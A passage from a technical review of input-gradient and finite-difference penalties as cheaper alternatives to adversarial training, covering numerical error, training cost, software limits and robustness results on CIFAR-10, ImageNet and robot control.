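| Central difference | 0.0056 | 0.000016 | 0.23 | 0.026 |

The central difference is much more accurate than the forward difference on a smooth loss, but it takes an extra evaluation because it cannot reuse the loss at x. It loses most of its advantage in a ReLU network, where the slope can jump at a kink within the step. When that happens, the central difference only halves the forward difference's error.

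The step of 0.01 that Finlay and Oberman use is 20 times the best 32-bit value, but the error bound is still only 0.005. In bfloat16, rounding alone could change the result by 0.78. The step itself might even be lost to rounding, because their maximum-norm probe moves each CIFAR-10 entry by 0.00018, while neighbouring bfloat16 numbers between 0.5 and 1 are 0.0039 apart. If a program stored the images in bfloat16 on a scale from 0 to 1, only pixels darker than about 0.06 would change. A program using bfloat16 would therefore have to keep at least the input and the loss in 32 bits, and rounding inside the network would still add error.

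The assumption that curvature is near 1 can also be badly wrong. *More Bits Won't Fix It* (2026) tests how well the gradient predicts the decrease in loss when a small set of weights in the Gemma-4 model moves a short distance downhill. At a distance of 0.00001, the actual decrease was between 0.33 and 1.18 times the predicted one. At 0.0001, the ratio was 0.18 or less on three of five prompts, and negative on one of those three. If constant curvature explained the ratio of 0.33, the curvature would have to be about 130,000 times the slope. For a loss of 1 and a curvature of 100,000, the best 32-bit step is 0.0000015 and the error bound is 0.15. These are weight gradients, and input gradients may behave better, but a designer should still measure the error at several values of h before relying on a default.

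Automatic differentiation has no truncation error, but it does have rounding error. *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention* (2026) examines attention, the operation by which transformer networks relate different parts of their input. Most large models use fused attention, which combines several steps into one GPU program. On eight sets of captured attention inputs, fused bfloat16 versions computed gradients for the queries, one of attention's inputs, with a median error about 2.2 times the size of the true gradient. Unfused versions had errors of 0.003 to 0.004 times its size.

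### Passes per training step

We can compare the computation each method needs by counting passes, where a pass is one trip through all the layers, forwards or backwards. Plain training takes two passes. A random VJP with double backpropagation takes four, because it goes forwards to the logits, back to the input to get Jᵀw, and then back through both of those passes to get the weight derivatives. A finite difference along the loss gradient takes five, because it goes forwards from x, back to find g, forwards again from x + hd, and then back from each of the two losses.

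| Training step | Passes | Example | Multiple of plain training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Exact Jacobian, C classes | 2C + 2 | 22 for C = 10 | 11 |
| Random VJP, double backpropagation | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Difference along a random direction | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Difference along the loss gradient | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Power iteration, k rounds | 2k + 3 | 9 for k = 3 | 4.5 |
| PGD training, k steps | 2k + 2 | 8 for k = 3 | 4 |

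With 1,000 classes, the exact Jacobian needs 2,002 passes. The counts assume that the program differentiates the loss and the penalty together. If it differentiates them separately, it goes back through the forward pass more than once, and the totals rise to 5 for the random VJP and 3C + 2 for the exact Jacobian, where C is the number of classes. The total for the exact Jacobian agrees with Etmann's count.

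Counted in passes, finite differences save no computation. Along a random direction, the exact and approximate methods need the same number of passes. Along the loss gradient, double backpropagation needs four passes and the finite difference needs five. A forward-mode JVP also adds about as much work as the second evaluation in a forward difference. Any advantage of finite differences in training time must therefore come from memory use or from how efficiently the software runs each kind of pass.

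The counts also don't include the effect of parallel computation. Several random probes can run at the same time, an advantage that Tsyganov and colleagues stress for their own estimator. Power iteration and PGD must run their steps in sequence.

### Measured training times

Hoffman and colleagues timed the random VJP on a single GPU, and Finlay and Oberman timed the finite difference along the loss gradient. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* reports times for an exact loss-gradient penalty on a Swin transformer, an attention-based image network. The table gives each time as a multiple of plain training time on the same network.

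| Network and data | Method | Time |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | Random VJP | 1.3 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Random VJP | 2 |
| ResNeXt-34, CIFAR-10 | Difference along the gradient | 2.5 |
| ResNeXt-34, CIFAR-10 | PGD training, 7 steps | 5.3 to 5.9 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Difference along the gradient | 1.6 to 1.7 |
| Swin, ImageNet | Exact loss-gradient penalty | 2.5 |
| Swin, ImageNet | PGD training, 3 steps | 3.9 |

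Most of the measured times agree well with the pass counts. The Swin study counts five passes for its penalty and eight for three-step PGD, a ratio of 0.625. The measured times were 1.848 and 2.943 seconds per batch, a ratio of 0.63. The study did not use mixed precision, so its times do not show how fast the penalty would run in 16-bit training.

Finlay and Oberman found that training with seven-step PGD took less than six times as long as plain training, rather than the expected eight. This is probably because an attack needs only input gradients, so its backward passes can skip computing weight gradients. In a layer with a weight matrix, a forward pass takes one matrix multiplication, a backward pass that computes only input gradients takes one, and a backward pass that also computes weight gradients takes two. Plain training therefore takes three multiplications per layer, while seven-step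 PGD takes 7 × 2 + 3 = 17, or 5.7 times as many.

On ImageNet, Finlay and Oberman's penalty raised the training time on four consumer GPUs from 20.3 hours to between 32.6 and 33.9. They describe this as a 50% increase, but their figures give 61 to 67%. The increase is still smaller than on CIFAR-10, perhaps because loading and preparing the larger images took up a greater share of the training time without the penalty.

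They also compared their method with double backpropagation and found it about 10% faster on MNIST networks and 50% faster on CIFAR-10 networks. This speedup would not be expected from the pass counts. One plausible cause is memory, since double backpropagation has to keep the intermediate values of both the forward pass and the first backward pass. The gain may also depend on the software of the time. Training the Swin network with the exact penalty took 2.5 times as long as plain training, the same multiple as for the finite difference on CIFAR-10.

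### When software rules out double backpropagation

Very large models depend on three techniques that complicate second derivatives. Sharded training, such as PyTorch's FSDP, splits the weights across many GPUs and gathers each part only when it is needed. Checkpointing discards intermediate values during the forward pass and recomputes them during the backward pass. Fused attention, such as FlashAttention, avoids storing the full table of interactions between parts of the input and uses a hand-written backward pass. Double backpropagation needs the derivative of that backward pass, which the library may not provide.

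Lin, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation*, ran into all three limits. They trained a generator and a critic, which they call a discriminator, with 8 billion parameters each. None of the three techniques supported the second derivatives needed for R1, the usual penalty on the squared length of the discriminator's input gradient, so they used a noise difference instead:

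λ|D(x) − D(x + σz)|²,

where D is the discriminator's single logit and z is a vector of independent standard normal numbers. For small σ, the average over z is λσ²|∇D|², by the same argument as for Hutchinson's identity. They set λ to 100, with σ = 0.01 for images and 0.1 for videos, so the equivalent weights on the exact penalty are 0.01 and 1.

Without the penalty, the discriminator's loss quickly fell to zero and the generator produced plain coloured plates. With it, training remained stable. The approximation was therefore good enough to prevent collapse, but Lin and colleagues could not compare it with the exact penalty. At σ = 0.01, the noise typically changes the logit by 0.01 where the gradient has length 1. They trained in bfloat16 mixed precision, and if the program stored a logit near 1 in that format, rounding could shift the difference between the clean and noisy logits by almost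 as much. In the smaller-scale comparison in *ROAD*, a noise penalty of this kind gave clearly worse images than an exact one.

The obstacle is smaller in 2026 but has not disappeared. *Adversarial Flow Models* (2025) reuses the approximation of Lin and colleagues to avoid double backpropagation. *AgentGarten* (2026), published in October, reports that its fused attention still does not support a second backward pass, but finds a way to compute the exact penalty without one. Its discriminator consists of a large frozen network, whose weights do not change, and a small trainable head. Let A be the Jacobian of the frozen network at x, and u the gradient of the head's output with respect to the features it receives. The program then does the following:

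1. Compute the input gradient g = Aᵀu with one VJP. The penalty is |g|².
2. Compute v = Ag with one JVP through the frozen network.
3. Treat v as a constant and differentiate 2u·v with respect to the head's weights.

Step 3 gives the exact derivative of |g|², because only u depends on the trainable weights. Only the small head needs second derivatives, so the program never differentiates the backward pass of the fused attention. If the large network were also being trained, A would depend on the weights too, and the method would miss part of the derivative. Lin and colleagues got better results from training the whole discriminator than from freezing most of it, so using this shortcut would have reduced the quality of their results.

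ROAD, which applies an exact-derivative penalty to text-to-image training, also keeps a large image encoder frozen and trains only the heads.

A penalty on a JVP raises different software problems. Much of the recent experience with them comes from one-step image generators such as MeanFlow, whose training target contains a JVP of the network. *Transition Models* (2025) calls JVPs incompatible with FlashAttention and FSDP and replaces them with a finite difference that runs about twice as fast. A month later, *Large Scale Diffusion Distillation via Score-Regularized Continuous-Time Consistency* (2025) removed both limits with a custom attention program and layers that pass the direction along with their ordinary output. *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models* (2026) uses JVPs in its discriminator's training objective and combines them with sharding and checkpointing, using PyTorch's unfused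 attention. *MeanFlowNFT* (2026) still uses finite differences because PyTorch's JVP function is computationally demanding and does not fully support FSDP.

Results on accuracy are mixed. *MeanFlow Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) reports that central differences with steps between 0.001 and 0.01 perform about as well as exact JVPs. *Efficient JPEG Restoration in the Wavelet Domain via Mean Flows* (2026) rejects finite differences because a modest gain in speed does not justify a biased derivative. It also warns that the training loss can closely match the loss from exact derivatives even when the derivatives themselves do not match. Computing the exact JVP in segments cut its peak memory from 15.75 to 6.16 GiB without changing the running time.

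These generators usually treat the JVP as a constant, which is much less demanding than using it in a sensitivity penalty. *Modular MeanFlow* (2025) reports that the JVP then adds under 20% to the time. A penalty has to differentiate the JVP with respect to the weights, so the program cannot discard intermediate values as forward mode normally does (*OMP*, 2025), and memory use rises well above that of ordinary backpropagation.

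### Whether the error helps

Finlay and Oberman argue that the truncation error is useful because penalising it also discourages curvature. For a short step, their penalty is approximately

(|g| + hκ/2)²,

where κ is the curvature of the loss along d. Upward curvature makes the penalty larger, so training reduces it. But downward curvature makes the penalty smaller, and at κ = −2|g|/h the penalty vanishes, as it does for any loss that rises and falls back within one step. With h = 0.01, this would take a downward curvature 200 times the slope, so the danger is greater for long steps.

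The size of the curvature term is also uncertain. For a smooth loss, the linear-prediction error ω shrinks with the square of the distance. The undefended CIFAR-10 network's ω of 1.80 at distance 0.5 would then imply a finite-difference error of at most 0.07 at h = 0.01. That is about 2% of the mean gradient, which seems too small to explain the large drop in ω after training. However, ω less than doubled between distances 0.5 and 1 instead of quadrupling, so the error at short distances could be larger. Comparing ω with that of a network trained on the exact penalty would help to settle this, but Finlay and Oberman report no such network.

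In ReLU networks, a stronger argument for finite differences is that an exact slope penalty does not train the biases. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) points out that an exact penalty on the slope with respect to an internal representation also does not train the earlier layers that produce that representation. In both cases, the slope depends on these parameters only through which units are on, so its derivative with respect to them is zero almost everywhere.

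Consider a single unit, f(x) = a max(0, wx + b), with positive a and w. Its slope is aw when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, so the exact derivative of the squared slope with respect to b is zero at almost every input. But raising b turns the unit on for more inputs, so the average squared slope rises at the rate ρa²w, where ρ is the density of inputs near the kink. A finite difference with a fixed direction captures this effect because its value depends on b whenever the step crosses the kink. Averaged over inputs, the derivative of the squared finite difference is exactly ρa²w for any short step, which matches the true rate. Shorter steps make the estimate noisier, because they cross the kink for fewer inputs and each crossing contributes more. None of this applies to smooth activations, which many transformers use.

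Experiments on a related penalty also favour finite differences. Karakida, Takase and colleagues (*Understanding Gradient Regularization in Deep Learning*, 2022) penalise the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, not the inputs, to improve accuracy on new data. They compare double backpropagation with a forward difference, which takes the gradient at the current weights θ and again at θ′, a short step along that gradient. Here the finite difference does save arithmetic, because it needs about 6L matrix multiplications for L layers instead of 9L. It was more than twice as fast on residual networks.

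The forward difference also gave better test accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Accuracy was highest when θ′ was about 0.1 times the gradient away from θ, which is a fairly long step. Very short steps were numerically unstable. A backward difference, which steps downhill, did less well. The benefit seems to come from information further uphill. Inaccuracy in the derivative does not help in itself, since the leading truncation errors of the two differences have the same size and opposite signs.

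If the penalty is (γ/2) times the squared gradient and the step is ε times the gradient, the update combines two weight gradients:

(1 − γ/ε) × (gradient at θ) + (γ/ε) × (gradient at θ′).

This has the same form as the mixture in DataGrad, with weights in place of inputs. When γ = ε, only the gradient at θ′ remains. This case is closely related to sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains on the loss at a nearby point where the loss is higher. Karakida and colleagues got their best accuracies close to this setting. The long step may therefore work because it is a different training method, not because it approximates the penalty better. Their results also concern accuracy on clean data, so they do not show that a long step in input space improves robustness.

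One study reports an unstable finite-difference penalty. *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians* finds that better image generators have denoisers with larger Jacobian eigenvalues, and tries to increase those eigenvalues in training. Let r be the denoiser's current error, its output minus the clean image. The paper's direct version uses the difference

τ|f(x − δr) − f(x)|²,

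with τ = 0.0005 and δ set by a target response of 5. Training diverged at every larger τ tried. Even at this strength, FID was about 65, compared with 59 without the term.

It is hard to draw conclusions about finite differences from this study. Its stated aim was to increase the response, but the printed formula adds the term to the loss, which would reduce the response. If the program subtracted the term instead, divergence would be expected, because a network can lower such a loss without limit by becoming more sensitive. The study also did not try an exact derivative in the same role.

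Its main method also takes a finite step, but compares the output at the altered input with the clean image instead of with f(x). This term cannot fall below zero. Training was stable at τ = 1 and improved FID from 59.8 to 54.4. With random steps in place of r, the same comparison acts as a Frobenius penalty plus extra weight on the ordinary denoising loss. This version improved FID to 56.1 at τ = 0.1, but was too strong at τ = 1 and worsened FID to 63.2. Since finite steps worked in both versions, the instability probably came from the direct objective rather than the finite difference.

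## Whether derivative penalties can match adversarial training

Training with a gradient penalty can be much faster than training on multi-step attacks, but the speed matters only if the resulting networks are about as robust. A fair comparison needs the same network, strong attacks and similar accuracy on clean images, since both methods can trade clean accuracy for robustness. Few published experiments meet all these conditions.

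### Early results with finite differences

In 2019, Finlay and Oberman reported that their finite-difference penalty was competitive with adversarial training. They trained ReLU networks on CIFAR-10 with the squared 1-norm penalty and with seven-step PGD. They then ran four attacks on 1,000 test images and counted the most successful attack on each image. The table gives error rates:

| Training | Clean images | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 8/255 |
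|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 4.4% | 70.8% | 98.9% |
| PGD, radius 2/255 | 6.2% | 16.8% | 53.9% |
| PGD, radius 8/255 | 16.3% | 22.9% | 46.0% |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 0.1 | 6.5% | 24.9% | 70.4% |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 1 | 9.0% | 18.5% | 58.7% |

Finlay and Oberman put the advantage of adversarial training at about 5 points. Under attack at 8/255, that figure matches only the network adversarially trained at 2/255, whose error is 4.8 points lower than that of the network trained with the stronger penalty. The network adversarially trained at 8/255 has an error 12.7 points lower, but it also makes many more errors on clean images, so the one trained at 2/255 is the better comparison. That network has a lower error than the stronger penalty's network in all three columns. The penalty's remaining advantage is that training took about half as long.

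Even the stronger penalty may have been too weak. A small rise in ‖g‖₁ increases the penalty λ‖g‖₁²/N by 2λ‖g‖₁/N times that rise. To first order, an attack of radius ε adds ε‖g‖₁ to the loss, which grows by ε times the same rise, so the penalty acts like an attack of radius 2λ‖g‖₁/N. For λ = 1, N = 3,072 and a gradient with 1-norm 10, this radius is about 1.7/255. Reaching 8/255 would require a 1-norm of about 48, and the radius shrinks as training makes the gradient smaller.

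The squared 2-norm penalty did better than PGD training under Euclidean attacks. The mean distance to the nearest adversarial image was 0.81 for the penalty with λ = 1, 0.74 for PGD training at 8/255 and 0.12 without a defence. But this test favoured the penalty because the PGD networks had been trained on per-pixel attacks. The penalised network also misclassified 20.3% of clean images.

Finlay and Oberman also certified this network with randomised smoothing. The method classifies many noisy copies of an image, takes a majority vote and calculates how much the image can be altered before the vote could change. They expected the network to do about as well as networks trained on noisy images, because such training resembles a gradient penalty. At a Euclidean radius of 0.5, the certified error was 63% for the penalised network, 57% for a network trained with noise and 43% for one trained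 with both noise and attacks.

The ImageNet experiments included no adversarially trained network for comparison, because training one would have taken too long. Results are given as top-5 error, the share of images whose correct class is not among the five highest scores. The network trained with the penalty at λ = 1 had an error of 10.3% on clean images, 52.8% under attacks of size 2/255 and 95.9% at 8/255, compared with 6.9%, 90.2% and 98.9% for the undefended network. The penalty helped considerably against the smaller attacks but hardly at all against the larger ones. It used the squared 2-norm, which does not match a per-pixel attack.

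### A gradient penalty on a vision transformer

Much stronger evidence for derivative penalties comes from *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, in which Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba penalise the 1-norm of the loss gradient at clean images. They use exact double backpropagation, and training minimises

0.8 × loss + 1.2 × (ε/σ)‖g‖₁, with ε = 4/255.

σ = 0.225 is the standard deviation used to rescale the pixel values, so ε/σ is the attack radius in the network's input units. With equal weights, the sum would be proportional to the first-order estimate of the highest loss within ε. The weights 0.8 and 1.2 make the penalty 1.5 times as strong, which corresponds to an attack radius of 6/255.

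They started from a Swin transformer that had already learned to classify ordinary images, and trained it on ImageNet for 100 epochs. For comparison, they trained the same starting network on three-step PGD attacks, using the recipe behind the best ImageNet results at the time. The table gives accuracy on clean images and under AutoAttack:

| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
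| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% |
| PGD, radius 4/255 | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% |

The gap grows from 0.4 points at 1/255 to 4.5 points at 4/255. It might be larger at the small radii if the PGD network had been trained on attacks of that size. Under 100-step PGD, the gap keeps growing beyond 4/255 but stays below 10 points up to 32/255.

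A stronger penalty narrows the gap slightly. With weights of 0.6 and 1.4, robust accuracy at 4/255 rises to 52.5% and clean accuracy falls to about 76.2%. Interpolating between the two settings gives about 51.9% robust accuracy at the PGD network's clean accuracy of 77.2%, so the gap at equal clean accuracy is about 4.2 points.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues report a similar gap on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 39.6% robust accuracy for the penalty and 42.1% for PGD training. The penalised network was more accurate on clean images, at 77.7% compared with 69.8%. But the PGD baseline was weak. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests defences with AutoAttack, lists two one-step methods that reached 43.2% and 43.9% with the same architecture, PreActResNet-18. Both also had higher clean accuracy than either of the networks compared here. The ImageNet result is therefore more reliable.

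### Checks for gradient masking

Because the penalty shrinks the loss gradient, the tests have to rule out gradient masking. AutoAttack includes targeted attacks, which use losses other than the one in the penalty, and a gradient-free attack that makes 5,000 queries per image. Doubling the number of steps in the other attacks from 100 to 200 raised the attack success rate by only 0.02 points, and adding more attacks raised it by 0.08 points.

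Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also attacked the penalised network with adversarial images computed on the PGD-trained one. Its accuracy was 63.6% on these images, compared with 54% under 100 steps of PGD on the network itself. If masking had made the network's own gradients less useful for attacks, the images from the other network should have lowered accuracy more. Accuracy also fell smoothly to zero as the attack radius grew. Together, these checks make it unlikely that masking explains the result.

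### Where the remaining gap lies

The loss has almost the same slope and curvature at clean test images in the two robust networks. Its gradient has a mean Euclidean length of 0.31 in both, compared with 28.7 in the ordinary network. The spectral norm of its Hessian averages 0.79 with the penalty and 0.75 with PGD training, compared with about a million in the ordinary network. The penalty therefore reduced curvature as well as slope, although it contains no curvature term.

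Within 4/255 of a clean image, the average error of a linear approximation, measured as in ELLE, is more than twice as large for the penalised network as for the PGD network. The penalised network's gradient and curvature also rise faster along the path from a clean image to an attacked one. The PGD network has a slightly higher loss close to the clean image and a lower one further away. A derivative at x therefore misses some of the loss's behaviour away from x, as supporters of adversarial training argue, but for the penalised network this accounts for only a few points of accuracy at 4/255.

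Changing where the penalty measures the slope has a small effect. Ten more epochs with the penalty applied at images with Gaussian noise raised robust accuracy from 51.7% to 52.0%. Starting from the PGD-trained network, one epoch with the penalty at PGD images gave 56.5%, slightly above plain PGD training, so most of that robustness came from adversarial training.

The direction of the gradient matters too. In both robust networks, the gradient is largest near the edges of objects, while in the ordinary network it is largest in flat areas. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a network to align the gradient of a class's logit with a map of the image's edges, without limiting the gradient's length. This alone gave 35.0% robust accuracy. But a gradient that looks like the image does not guarantee robustness. When they aligned only the gradient's absolute value, the network satisfied the objective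 with a gradient whose sign flipped rapidly between neighbouring pixels, and it gained no robustness. *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks*, a 2020 method that trains the Jacobian to resemble natural images, has only 0.26% robust accuracy on RobustBench.

### Why smooth activations matter

Earlier gradient penalties had a similar formula, so the difference in results needs an explanation. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute it to the activation function. They took a pre-trained ResNet-50 and replaced its ReLUs with GELU or SiLU, two smooth functions of similar shape. The replacement reduced accuracy to zero, so they retrained the networks for three epochs, and did the same with the ReLU version. They then trained copies of each network for 50 epochs with the penalty or with three-step PGD:

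| Activation | Penalty, clean | Penalty, robust | PGD training, clean | PGD training, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.9% | 6.8% | 59.5% | 31.6% |
| GELU | 60.3% | 30.0% | 59.3% | 32.6% |
| SiLU | 61.8% | 30.6% | 60.6% | 33.4% |

With smooth activations, the derivative penalty comes within 3 points of PGD training in robust accuracy and has slightly higher clean accuracy, but it fails with ReLU. The choice of activation changes the robust accuracy of PGD training by less than 2 points.

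A single ReLU unit has slope 0 for negative inputs and slope 1 for positive ones, so its slope at −0.1 does not reveal the steeper region that begins 0.1 away. SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) has slope 0.45 at −0.1 and 0.55 at 0.1. A penalty on its slope at −0.1 also reduces the weights that determine the slope at 0.1. More generally, if the curvature of the loss never exceeds M, the slope at distance r from x differs from the slope at x by at most Mr. A ReLU network has no such limit, because its slope can jump at a kink.

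A smooth activation is not enough, since the ordinary Swin network also uses GELU and its loss is extremely curved. Large weights make a smooth unit behave like ReLU. If a weight multiplies the input by 100, the gradual change in SiLU's slope happens over a hundredth of the distance. Training therefore has to keep the curvature low as well, and a slope penalty can help. In the unit aσ(wx + b), the slope is proportional to aw and the curvature to aw². Halving w at a fixed value of wx + b halves the slope but cuts the curvature to a quarter.

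The ReLU network's clean accuracy of 16.9% shows a failure of training more than a limit on what ReLU networks can achieve. The network could not fit the data at that penalty strength, and a weaker penalty might have given a better balance. Even smooth networks failed to train without an adaptive optimiser such as Adam and a low learning rate at the start, when the size of the gradient changes drastically. This may be another reason for the poor results of earlier studies.

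An activation can be too smooth for the best robustness. In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) varied the sharpness of the activation in adversarially trained CIFAR networks. Robust accuracy was highest when the activation's maximum second derivative was between 4 and 10. SiLU's is 0.5 and GELU's is about 0.8, so both are smoother than this range. Yu and colleagues ran each setting once and did not test gradient penalties, which rely more heavily on smoothness and may have a different optimum.

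*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) calls smooth activations the norm in modern architectures, and gives several vision transformers and EfficientNet as examples. The activation function is therefore less of an obstacle to gradient penalties than it was in 2019.

### One gradient against many attack steps

Roth and colleagues argued that a penalty on the loss gradient would protect poorly against iterative attacks, because a single backward pass may miss the most sensitive direction. The Swin result is a counterexample, since the penalty uses only one gradient per image at each update.

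The argument is right about what one gradient can miss, but training computes a new gradient at every update. In the earlier three-class example, the wrong classes have probabilities 0.1 and 0.002, and the gradient is (0.1, 0.006), although the boundary is closest along the second input. A penalty on the 1-norm still pushes down the Jacobian's entry of 3 for that input, but only a fiftieth as strongly as the entry of 1 for the first input. Under the squared 2-norm, the ratio would be about 1 to 830. The 1-norm therefore puts relatively more pressure on sensitivity that barely shows in the current gradient. As training reduces the gradient's larger entry, or uses images on which the third class is more likely, the penalty's pressure shifts towards the smaller entry. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues did not compare norms on ImageNet, so the importance of this effect is unknown.

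The comparison with FGSM shows that how training uses the gradient also matters. To first order, FGSM training has almost the same objective as the penalty. Yet on the Swin network, FGSM training with a random start suffered catastrophic overfitting. At epoch 57, the network's accuracy was 52% under FGSM and 9.8% under 100 steps of PGD. Even just before the collapse, it was 0.8 points less robust than the penalised network. Unlike FGSM training, an exact penalty at x does not encourage the network to curve the loss between x and a distant point.

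Training with one-step attacks can also work if something prevents that bending. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* reports robust accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 16/255 of 0% for FGSM with a random start, 19.6% for GradAlign, and 19.1% for N-FGSM, which adds stronger noise and needs no derivative penalty. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet at 8/255, Teymourian and colleagues report robust accuracy of 0% for plain FGSM, 15.5% for N-FGSM and 18.6% for SORA.

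### Whether the result extends to finite differences

The Swin study used exact derivatives, while Finlay and Oberman tested finite differences on ReLU networks. Neither experiment combined finite differences with smooth activations.

The curvature measurements suggest that the combination could work once training is under way. For a step of h = 0.01 in the network's input units, the truncation error is at most hM/2. If M is set to the penalised Swin network's average curvature of 0.79, this is about 0.004, a little over 1% of the mean gradient length. A finite difference would then penalise nearly the same quantity as the exact derivative.

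The start of training is more difficult. With a curvature of a million, the same formula gives 5,000, while the mean gradient length is 28.7. The average is so high partly because a few images have extreme values, but on those images the finite difference would measure the average slope over the step and could miss the slope at x entirely. This might make training more stable, because the loss can change only by a limited amount over a fixed step, but it might also leave the steepest points unpenalised. A designer could use a shorter step at first if rounding error stays small.

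For ReLU networks, finite differences may be the better choice. Finlay and Oberman's penalised network classified 91% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and 41% under attack at 8/255, whereas the exact penalty ruined the ReLU ResNet-50. This may be because a finite step can cross kinks and so train the biases, but the experiments also differ in dataset, network and penalty strength. Separating these causes would require training the same network with both activations and both estimators.

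### Theory and later experiments

There appears to be no published replication of the Swin result. Related work since 2024 offers some support but uses much smaller tests.

Wu and Li (2024), in *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks*, prove that a Jacobian penalty limits the first-order adversarial loss. For cross-entropy, |g| is at most √2 times the Frobenius norm of J. Because any number a is at most (1 + a²)/2, the first-order rise under a Euclidean attack satisfies

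ε|g| ≤ ε/2 + ε‖J‖².

For per-pixel attacks, the corresponding limit is ε times the sum of the absolute entries of J. These limits can be very loose. In the running example with a lead of 2 and ε = 0.1, the Euclidean limit is 1.05, while the first-order rise is 0.038. Because the resulting penalty may be too strong, Wu and Li multiply it by an adjustable factor, but the guarantee no longer holds if that factor is below 1. In their experiments on MNIST, smaller Jacobian norms were associated with better robustness.

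In *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, Johnson and Rim used MNIST to test a penalty that replaces PGD's search with information from the forward pass. The penalty matched three-step PGD training against attacks of up to 2% of the image's Euclidean length, and 40-step PGD training against attacks of up to 1.2%, but did worse than each against larger attacks.

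This is a weak test of whether derivative penalties can match adversarial training. Even with perturbations at 7.5% of the image's length, AutoAttack only reduced the undefended network's accuracy from 99.5% to 88.4%, so at 2% any defence had little room to improve it. On a harder task, CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, *Layer-wise Derivative Controlled Networks* (2026) reports that its derivative penalty improved accuracy under ten-step PGD by only about one percentage point.

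### Benchmark standings

The CIFAR-10 table on RobustBench puts these methods in a wider context. The figures below, from April 2026, are for per-pixel attacks of 8/255:

| Method | Network | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best entry, adversarial training | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| TRADES | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.9% | 53.1% |
| LLR | WideResNet-40-8 | 86.3% | 52.8% |
| PGD training, 2018 | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
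| CURE | ResNet-18 | 83.1% | 38.5% |

LLR, which penalises departures from linearity, has much higher robust accuracy than the original PGD entry and almost matches TRADES. CURE is less robust than both LLR and TRADES. The best ResNet-18 trained without extra images has 52.5% robust accuracy, 14 percentage points more than CURE with the same kind of network.

Much of the lead at the top of the leaderboard comes from scale. The best entry is a very large network trained on 300 million additional synthetic images. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) also credits extra data for progress on CIFAR-10, and larger networks for progress on ImageNet. Among the public ImageNet models that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested at 4/255, adversarially trained networks reached 35.0% with ResNet-50, 56.2% with the base-size Swin and 59.6% with a larger Swin. The difference between these architectures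 is much greater than the gap between the gradient penalty and PGD training on the base-size Swin. A derivative penalty might gain as much from extra data and larger networks, but no leaderboard entry tests one at that scale.

### Robot control

Gradient penalties are now also used in robotics, where the usual concern is a shifted camera or a noisy motor rather than an attacker. *RobustVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies one to vision-language-action models, which choose a robot's movements from camera images and a written instruction. The paper fine-tunes the model by reinforcement learning, in which the robot practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

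Their theory gives an upper bound on the reward the robot loses when its observations are wrong by up to ε. The bound grows with λε, where λ is a bound on the norm of the policy's Jacobian. It also contains the factor Lᴴ, where H is the number of time steps and L measures how strongly the environment amplifies small differences. With L = 1.1 and 100 steps, this factor is about 13,800, so the bound is too loose to predict a robot's performance, although it does show why sensitivity matters.

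The penalty is the squared gradient of the log-probability of the chosen action with respect to the observation, capped at a maximum value. It is therefore closer to a loss-gradient penalty than to a penalty on the whole Jacobian. The cap prevents very large penalties, but the penalty is constant above it and so gives no training signal where the model is most sensitive. A second penalty limits how much the average action changes between updates, and training also adds noise to the observations and actions.

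Zhang and colleagues tested the method on simulated manipulation tasks. The table compares it with RIPT-VLA, a reinforcement-learning method without the penalties, and with a version that adjusts the training noise to the robot's success rate. It gives average success rates:

| Disturbance | RIPT-VLA | RobustVLA | RobustVLA, adjusted noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five kinds of altered images | 80.8% | 82.5% | 82.2% |
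| Three levels of action noise | 50.5% | 54.8% | 54.7% |
| Rotated images and action noise | 78.2% | 78.7% | 82.1% |

The improvement on altered images is 1.7 points. With both disturbances together, the penalties add only half a point until the training noise also adapts. Removing either penalty lowered success in one combined test, so both seem to contribute. The experiments included neither adversarial attacks nor adversarial training, so they don't show whether a gradient penalty could replace adversarial training for robots.
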